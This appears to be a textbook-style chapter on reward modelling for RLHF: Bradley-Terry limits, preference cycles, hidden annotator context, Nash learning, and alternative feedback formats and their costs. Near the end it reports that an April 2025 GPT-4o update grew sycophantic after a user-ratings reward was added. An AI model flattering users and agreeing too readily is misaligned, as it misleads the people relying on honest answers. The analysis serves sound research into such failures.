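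If two annotators agree on about 73% of pairs, a reward model with 73% accuracy may still have room to improve. Suppose that for every pair, 84% of annotators would choose the same answer. Two random annotators then agree about 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), but a model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random annotator 84% of the time. If annotators were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they would also agree about 73% of the time, but no model could exceed about 73% accuracy. Collecting several labels for each pair would distinguish these cases, which the agreement rate alone cannot do.

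Newer reward models do not score much higher, though the benchmarks differ. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model that averages 68.6 out of 100 on four benchmarks. Its scores range from 57.9 to 81.7, so the score depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. Outsiders can rarely check the human data behind such models. According to Lambert's textbook, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

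### Preferences that form a cycle

Under the Bradley-Terry model, some preference probabilities determine others. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both reward gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and 88% should prefer A to C. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this restriction in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* by counting free parameters. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities for $n$ answers, but the model has only $n-1$ free parameters. With nine answers, eight parameters have to account for 36 probabilities.

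The mismatch is worst when preferences form a cycle. For example, three groups of equal size might rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, since A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

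Everyone in this example chooses consistently, and the cycle appears only when the groups' choices are pooled. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar case and calls the Bradley-Terry assumption wasteful, because satisfying it would mean keeping one person's choices and discarding the rest. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes pooled human judgements and judge models' verdicts as routinely intransitive, meaning they contain such cycles.

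The problem is hard to detect from the training loss. In the three-group example, the Bradley-Terry fit has an average loss of 0.693, while a model that predicted the size of every majority exactly would have a loss of 0.637. An engineer would probably attribute such a small gap to ordinary noise.

### Hidden differences between annotators

Pooling can distort the scores even without a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, instructions or mood. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

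The Borda count can rank answers differently from the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, averaging 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, averaging 70%. The fitted model therefore scores B above A and predicts that about 58% of people will prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. If the dataset had contained only A and B, A would have scored higher. The order of two answers can thus depend on which other answers the team sampled.

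Annotators could exploit this. If the 60% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to give voters an incentive to misreport. Changing the voting rule would not remove every such problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these is that the order of two options should not depend on a third.

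Counting votes also leaves out how much each outcome matters. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average when the chatbot mentions the grant, but the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 lower than omitting it, because 80% of users prefer that it be omitted.

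Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores still rank answers by average benefit if the hidden differences act like noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Fatigue or carelessness might roughly meet this condition, but income does not, because it affects the value of the grant information far more than the value of most other answers. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, so the limitation is in the data as well as in Bradley-Terry.

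Their experiment used human labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input did not show which criterion they had used. The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

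They also tested a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, intended to capture disagreement among annotators. The cautious version uses the 1st percentile of that distribution as the answer's score, so an answer that some annotators would strongly reject scores low.

| Labels and type of reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
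| Helpfulness, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came entirely from the cautious scoring, and predicting a distribution did not help by itself. These figures describe the reward models' choices between prepared responses, so they do not show that a policy trained on the cautious scores would resist jailbreaks. The distributions look more promising as a diagnostic. In another version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in the scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture. A team could use a drop like that to find conflicting instructions in its data even if nobody had recorded them.

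### Context and framing

The account so far assumes that each annotator has a fixed ranking, which is an idealisation. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert summarises his 2023 paper with Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick on the history of the idea that a single number can represent what people want. The usual justification for this idea is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, behaves as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. Lambert argues that RLHF satisfies essentially none of these axioms, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing and involve several qualities at once.

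Some of these effects are systematic, which makes them worse than random noise for a reward model. The opening words of an answer can sway annotators too much, and many annotators favour length, certain formatting or agreement with their own stated views. A reward model that learns these patterns predicts the labels correctly, so testing it on held-out pairs from the same annotators will not reveal the problem. Collecting more labels of the same kind will not remove the bias either.

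Paid contractors who follow a long instruction document may choose differently from people who use the product, and Lambert lists as an open question whether the contractors' labels transfer to end users. Another open question, which the textbook credits to John Schulman, is whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may reward flattery.

### Models that compare two answers

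A model that gives each answer a single score can't represent a cycle. The most direct alternative is a pair preference model, which reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. It can learn any pattern of majorities, but ranking eight answers takes 28 comparisons, while a reward model needs only eight scores. The prediction can also depend on the order of the answers, and running both orders to cancel that effect brings the total to 56.

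Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of this cost with what they call a general preference model. It reads each answer once and represents it as a vector. In the simplest case, the vectors have two coordinates, and the log-odds that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

$$s(a \succ b) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping the answers flips the sign, so the order of presentation does not affect which answer the model prefers. If the second coordinate is always 1, the formula reduces to $a_1 - b_1$, which is Bradley-Terry. If the vectors for A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart and have a squared length of 0.80, each comparison in the cycle has log-odds of 0.69, and the model predicts the two-thirds majorities of the three-group example. The full model sums several such terms, weighted according to the prompt.

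On constructed cycles, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. This result was inevitable and does not show how much cycles reduce accuracy on real datasets. Zhang and colleagues also report consistent gains over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model mentioned above averages 68.6, and a counterpart that reads both answers together averages 69.0. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also reports an average that excludes RewardBench because of data contamination, and on that average the counterpart scores lower, at 62.9 against 64.3. Being able to represent cycles therefore seems to help little on ordinary test pairs.

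### Nash learning from human feedback

A preference model creates a new difficulty for RL, because an answer no longer has a score to maximise. In the three-group cycle, every answer loses to some other answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn training into a game between two policies. Each policy answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. They look for the policy

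$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average probability that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In the three-group example, it gives A, B and C with equal probability.

Munos and colleagues argue that this suits a divided population better than a reward does. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the population, A has a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than B or C. A policy that maximised the score alone would always answer A, although 66% of people prefer C. The Nash policy gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%. However, the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF already makes the two policies less different. The fitted scores are only about 0.013 apart, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that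 gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal policy picks A 38% of the time.

With a stable majority, Nash learning can be harsher on the minority than Bradley-Terry. When 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, answer A beats both of the others, so the Nash policy always gives A, which 40% of annotators like least. Bradley-Terry gives the highest score to B, which every annotator ranks first or second. In the Pell Grant example, the Nash policy would never mention the grant. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects more generally that the Nash objective is pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent, and proposes using a Markov chain on a graph of pairwise preferences instead.

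In Nash-MD, the current policy writes one answer and an opponent, a blend of the current and initial policies, writes another. The preference model estimates the probability that people prefer the policy's answer, and the policy learns from that probability minus one half, with a KL penalty. Many game-solving methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, so a team would have to store many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues proved that the latest Nash-MD policy itself converges, though their proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities rather than neural networks. Each update requires a second answer and a comparison, and sampling from the blend requires both the current and initial policies.

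Munos and colleagues tried the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred the best of 12 game-based variants to an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, but only five of the 12 won more than half of their comparisons with the baseline. A variant trained purely against the initial model won 14.8%. They say the experiment does not show that the game-based approach is better, because the two approaches relied on different learned models and nobody tuned them thoroughly.

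A larger gain comes from a practical version of another method, Direct Nash Optimization. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented it with GPT-4o as the source of feedback. In each round, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, then GPT-4o adds one of its own and rates them all against a rubric. The policy then trains directly on pairs with clearly different ratings. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B Instruct's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

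These gains don't show that modeling cycles helps, because the practical version gives each answer a rating, and ratings, like Bradley-Terry scores, cannot form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this version loses the theory's guarantees. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's own answers was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, so the policy may have learned a good deal from GPT-4o's writing. GPT-4o also judged the final comparison, and every result comes from a single run. When open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as the source of feedback, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%.

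More recent work extends the approach. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) pits each policy against several opponents at once and reports better instruction following than two-player methods. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a general preference model as the reward in online RL and computes a separate advantage for each of the model's dimensions. However, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* cites evidence that general preference models remain vulnerable to over-optimisation, even though they do not rely on a single score.

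### When the right order is enough

Supporters of Bradley-Terry can accept that its probabilities are wrong, because a reward model may only need to put answers in the correct order. Sun and colleagues argue this in a 2025 paper, which Fang and colleagues cite for fitting reward models as ordinary classifiers. If a team samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, all models that rank the answers correctly will pick the same one, even if their scores differ.

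The defence is weaker for RL, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 1, and another writes answers that score 5 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 1.5, but wins only 48% of comparisons with the first, even if Bradley-Terry describes people's choices perfectly. Munos and colleagues make a similar point about the difference between maximising a score and winning comparisons.

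A correct order also has to exist. Careless mistakes by annotators who want the same thing usually leave it intact. A cycle has no correct order, and in a divided population the order depends on whether the team wants to follow the majority, the Borda count or the average benefit. Vincent Conitzer led a 2024 position paper, co-written by Lambert, arguing that developers should make that decision deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences.

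A team can find out which case it is in with a modest amount of extra labelling. If several annotators compare all three pairs among the same three answers, the team can see any cycles and how much the annotators disagree. If it also records who made each choice and under which instructions, it can fit separate reward models to different groups and look for prompts where the models rank the answers differently. A single Bradley-Terry model is easy to fit and probably adequate if the groups agree on the order. If they disagree, a general preference model will describe the split more accurately, but the team still has to decide whose preference the policy should follow.

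## Collecting human feedback other than pairwise choices

A pairwise choice shows only which of two answers a person prefers. People can also say how much better one answer is, rank several answers, score each one separately, mark the sentence that contains a mistake, or explain what is wrong with it. Each format needs its own loss function. Researchers disagree most about whether reward models need training data on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and whether people can report that strength reliably.

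### Graded preferences and rankings

Many labelling interfaces already ask for strength. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, where the even number of options rules out ties. Most teams discard the strength before training, but Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models put it into the Bradley-Terry loss as a margin $m$:

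$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this loss with one of their own, which moves $m$ outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The value of $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. The margin loss raises this to 0.50 for a slight preference and 0.88 for a strong one, because it is designed to produce a gap of at least $m$. The scaled loss leaves the slight preference at 0.27 and raises the strong one to 0.81, as if the strong pair appeared in the data three times.

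Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 6,766 pairs with each loss. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Using preference strength therefore helped a little, but only with the scaled loss. A plausible reason is that the margin loss requires a particular gap in reward units, which the annotators never saw, while the scaled loss uses their labels only to weight the pairs.

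The labels were also noisy. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and their agreement on direction and strength was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgements for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged close to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, though much of that rise is automatic because the filter removes disagreement. The filter also removes pairs on which different groups of people want different things.

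Ranking several answers at once is another way to get more from each prompt. The Plackett-Luce model, which Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, use for robot training, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. For answers ranked $y_1$ to $y_K$, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)},$$

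and the loss is its negative logarithm. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the top one comes first with probability 0.67, and the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the expected order has a probability of 0.49. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The alternative is to split each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. The full ranking is better in theory, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent pieces of evidence, but the experimental results are less clear. Katkuri and colleagues had a vision-language model rank three to five images of a simulated robot's progress, then trained reward models on either the full rankings or the pairs. Neither approach was consistently better, and they cite a study in which splitting the rankings gave better results with less computation. Because a model did the ranking, these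 results don't show how well people rank. Katkuri and colleagues note that people may struggle to rank a whole list when the differences are subtle.

### Ratings

A rating is a score for one answer, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. The usual loss is the squared error between the reward model's output and the annotator's score $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2.$$

Adding a constant to every score does not affect the Bradley-Terry loss, but it does change the loss for predicting ratings, so ratings put answers to different prompts on a common scale.

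HelpSteer2 is a rare dataset in which feedback formats can be compared on the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, and then compared the two answers to each prompt.

| Training signal | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | Squared error | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | Squared error | 93.0 |
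| Plain choices | Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Choices with strength | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with strength | Squared error, then scaled | 93.7 |

Ratings did slightly better than plain choices, and using both did best. Extrapolating the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1. All these differences are small, but they don't support the idea that ratings are too noisy to train on.

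The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences, which may explain why Wang and colleagues got poor results in early experiments that turned ratings into preference pairs.

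Comparing answers to different prompts is another way to link their scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar. However, the labels came from an existing reward model, which can compare any two answers, while a person may not know what it means to ask whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

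### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chat users see one answer at a time, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating usually has no second answer to pair with it. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the policy directly on these ratings. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

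Let $\rho = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss for one labelled answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_{+}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z))\big] & \text{thumbs up,}\\[2pt] \lambda_{-}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-\rho))\big] & \text{thumbs down.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. Training raises the probability of good answers and lowers the probability of bad ones, relative to this baseline. The weights $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad labels, so a team with nine thumbs up for every thumbs down can give the thumbs down more weight.

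The Bradley-Terry loss is steepest on the pairs a model gets most wrong, whereas the KTO loss is steepest near the reference point. KTO's slope falls by more than 90% once $|\beta(\rho - z)|$ reaches 4. This limits the damage from a mistaken label on an answer the policy would hardly ever write, but KTO may also fail to learn good answers that are hard for the policy.

### Marked passages and written critiques

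One score for a long answer does not show where the mistake is. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer is false, a low score for the whole answer also discourages the nine good sentences. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the faulty passages in answers to factual questions and name the type of error. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The factual model classifies each sentence as right or wrong, and the policy receives that reward at the end of the sentence rather than the answer. However, annotators have to find the exact passage, and the team has to decide how much each type of error counts.

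A written critique can contain still more information, but a reward model needs a number. One solution is to leave out the reward model. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues gave a language model its own answer and a person's critique of it, had the model write improved versions, and fine-tuned it on the best of them with the ordinary SFT loss.

Researchers can also train a model to write a justification before it states its choice. Wang and colleagues did this using justifications that their annotators wrote for every preference. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained to state only the choice scored 90.0, so the justifications appear to have made the model worse. Every Bradley-Terry model did better than both. The justifications may still be useful to the people who write the labelling instructions, because they show why annotators disagree.

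### Response time as a sign of strength

People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, so a labelling tool could measure strength by timing each choice, without asking another question. Raw times are misleading because some annotators are slower than others and some answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one annotator.

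Within a group, they sort the comparisons from fastest to slowest. For each comparison $i$, the reward model predicts a gap $s_i$ between the chosen and rejected answers. The loss is the Plackett-Luce loss, applied to comparisons instead of answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\exp s_i}{1+\sum_{j=i}^{k}\exp s_j}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. It makes the model predict positive gaps as well as order them correctly. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a team can mix data with and without response times.

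On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the training data. It did not do so on real comparisons of language model answers from the MultiPref dataset, in which four people judged each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was a poor signal in this dataset. The annotators also gave reasons and said which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing.

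Annotator agreement was a much better signal of preference strength. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, averaged over 30 runs. The annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement costs more to collect than the other two signals because each pair needs several annotators.

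### Trade-offs that choices cannot settle

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that pairwise choices alone cannot always identify the better model, no matter how many are collected. Suppose models A and B answer the same three prompts. The table shows how much better A's answer is than B's on each prompt, in some unit of value, under two possible sets of preferences.

| Prompt | A minus B, first case | A minus B, second case | Recorded choice |
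|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +1 | A |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | B |
| Total | +8 | −1 | B wins two of three |

A is the better model in the first case and B in the second, but the recorded choices are identical. Any algorithm given only the choices must pick the same model both times, so it picks the worse model in one of the cases. Whitfill and Slocum's proof uses this argument. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, and the other makes two stylistic improvements, worth 0.2 units each.

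The argument applies only when a model cannot give the best answer to every prompt. If training could combine A's first answer with B's other two, pairwise choices would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum believe that real training involves such trade-offs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that the loss was higher at the end of training than at the start for 27 of 100 held-out pairs. This is consistent with trade-offs, but ordinary overfitting could also cause it.

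The frequency of choices doesn't reliably show the strength of a preference, even though the Bradley-Terry model infers one from the other. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error, or one without dangerous medical advice, so the two frequencies look the same even though the medical advice matters far more. Even if the formula were exactly right, a gap of 10 between two answers' scores would mean that about one person in 22,000 chose the lower-scored answer. Most datasets have a single label per pair, which is too few to estimate such a frequency directly.

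Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a related result for unlimited, error-free choices. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of skills, and post-training as learning which skill to use for which prompt. The model cannot tell all prompts apart, so it must use one skill for many of them. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is an objective on which training from choices falls short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. The theorem covers the worst case and does not show how often real objectives resemble it.

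The problem resembles the Pell Grant example, with prompts in place of people. If a model habitually checks its work, most of its answers may be slightly worse because they are longer, but checking may fix a few answers to hard prompts. Answers with checking would then lose most comparisons, even if checking raises the total value. To test this, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi paired two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, usually preferred the answer without backtracking, though people may differ.

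To remedy this, they add a few judgements of size to the choices. They cite an earlier theorem from voting theory showing that the shortfall can be kept within a constant factor if the number of such judgements is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of options.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum measured how much better one answer was than another by asking people what they would pay for the improvement. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 over a response containing only a spreadsheet error message. A more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer.

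If $w$ is the stated value of moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

Whitfill and Slocum used a version of this loss that, like DPO, trains the policy directly. In their most direct test, two model versions differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which version they preferred as a whole. Training on payments favoured the preferred version in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, training on payments favoured it in 92% and DPO in 33%.

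The gains in ordinary training were smaller. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real judgements with each method:

| Measure | DPO | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on payments did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both models were weak, and an accuracy near 51% is close to guessing. In a simulation, training on exact reward differences gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so this shows what training could achieve with perfectly accurate judgements of those differences.

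Comparing payments between people requires several assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that value is proportional to money, so an improvement worth five dollars matters five times as much as one worth a dollar. They also divide each labeller's values by that labeller's standard deviation. This puts a generous labeller and a frugal one on the same scale, but it erases a real difference if one of them cares more about every improvement. If one labeller saw more medical questions than the others, the division would make those questions count for less. Their proof allows one person's values to be multiplied by any constant, and gives no reason to think two people's units become equal afterwards.

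No money changed hands, and people often name higher amounts in surveys than they would actually pay. This distorts the results if people exaggerate more for improvements that sound important, but not if everyone exaggerates by the same factor.

### The case for simple comparisons

More detailed labels can also make a ranking less accurate. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that converting graded comparisons to plain choices can reduce the number of judgements needed to recover the true order of items. Their proof covers a simple algorithm that adds up each item's results.

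Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and each person reports a preference strength of 1 or 3 with equal probability, whichever item they prefer. Counting each vote once gives A an average lead of 0.2 per person. Weighting each vote by its strength doubles the average lead to 0.4 but more than doubles the standard deviation, so a study would need about 26% more people to be equally sure that A is ahead.

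In this example, the strengths contain no information about the real gap between A and B. The same is true in Xu and colleagues' model, where the size of the gap affects which item a person chooses but not how strongly they say they prefer it. Strength is then pure noise, so discarding it must help. The theorem is a fair warning about careless grading, but it does not address Whitfill and Slocum's reason for wanting strength, which is that it may reflect the size of the gap. The theorem also concerns only the order of the items.

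There is better evidence that people agree more when they compare than when they rate. In Zhao, Lin and colleagues' *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each type of painting. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 groups. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained with equal numbers of each.

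Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions described images. Pairs of people agreed on 90% of comparisons between captions of the same image and 95% of comparisons between captions of different images. When the researchers converted the same people's ratings into comparisons, agreement was 85%. The 95% figure is high partly because the captions in those comparisons differed more in quality, which made them easier to judge.

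Comparisons in that study took about 9.5 seconds each and ratings 10.2, a difference that was not significant. Minni and colleagues cite a study of art in which comparisons took 10 seconds and ratings 27. People can look at a painting quickly, but comparing two long answers requires reading both. A team should therefore time its own annotators before assuming that comparisons will be cheaper.

High agreement does not guarantee useful labels. For example, annotators may all agree that one answer has fewer spelling mistakes without indicating whether those mistakes matter.

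### Combining ratings and comparisons

Several 2026 studies collect both ratings and pairwise comparisons and use each for what it does well. Zhao, Lin and colleagues used the comparisons to rank paintings, and used the paintings on which experts' ratings closely agreed to fix positions on a five-point scale. Two methods of combining the data gave almost identical scores, but without those fixed points the average difference between the methods' scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282.

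In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) combine ratings and comparisons in one statistical model by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. The model estimates that item's score along with all the others, so every rating and comparison contributes to the same scale. In simulations with 100 items, the method first used ratings to estimate the scores roughly, then selected mostly high-scoring items for comparison. With only one format, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted most heavily toward the best items, was about 0.6. Splitting the budget between ratings and comparisons raised it above 0.9, and any split that gave each format at least 10% worked about equally well.

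This setting was favourable because a few items were far better than the rest and a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating. The budget was also large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than anyone would collect for a single model answer. Mixing the formats brought no benefit when the researchers drew pairs at random and counted all items equally.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider smaller budgets. Their algorithm chooses each new judgement by how much it should reduce the expected selection error relative to its cost. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are useful early on, and comparisons become more useful once the contenders are clear. They warn that an algorithm that values every reduction in uncertainty will collect too many ratings, because ratings also reveal the pool's average quality, which doesn't help identify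 the best items. They too tested the method only in simulation, but a team could use ratings followed by comparisons to find the best of many sampled answers to a prompt.

### Feedback from users

Deployed products can collect far more feedback than paid annotators can provide. Lambert describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a ChatGPT interface that asks users to choose between two answers. In one case, the two answers were so similar that the choice would have been mostly noise. Some companies use this feedback only to evaluate models, while others may also train on it.

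OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows the danger of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, it said the update had added a reward based on these ratings. The company believed that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

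Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.8 higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer still scores 0.1 higher overall, but at a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores 0.3 higher. A team cannot determine the right weight from clicks alone.

The thumbs reward may not have been the sole cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the sycophancy. Its offline tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release did not have to pass a test specifically for sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like the answers is a poor safeguard against sycophancy because many users like flattery.

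Clicks also come only from users who choose to rate answers, and a thumbs down may mean that the answer was wrong, that it was slow, or that the user disliked a correct refusal.

### The cost of human data

Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, and the cost of larger ones can vary widely. A typical contract might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The team uses the early batches to correct the instructions and usually discards more of their data than it does from later batches. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 such batches.

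Collecting preference data costs more than the price per label suggests. Wang and colleagues discarded about 30% of their tasks because the annotators disagreed. They used three to five annotators per task, so each usable pair took four to seven judgements. The training code and tests also have to be ready before the first batch arrives, because preference data becomes less useful as the model changes. Vendors schedule specialists in mathematics and programming weeks ahead, so a team can't easily postpone a delivery.

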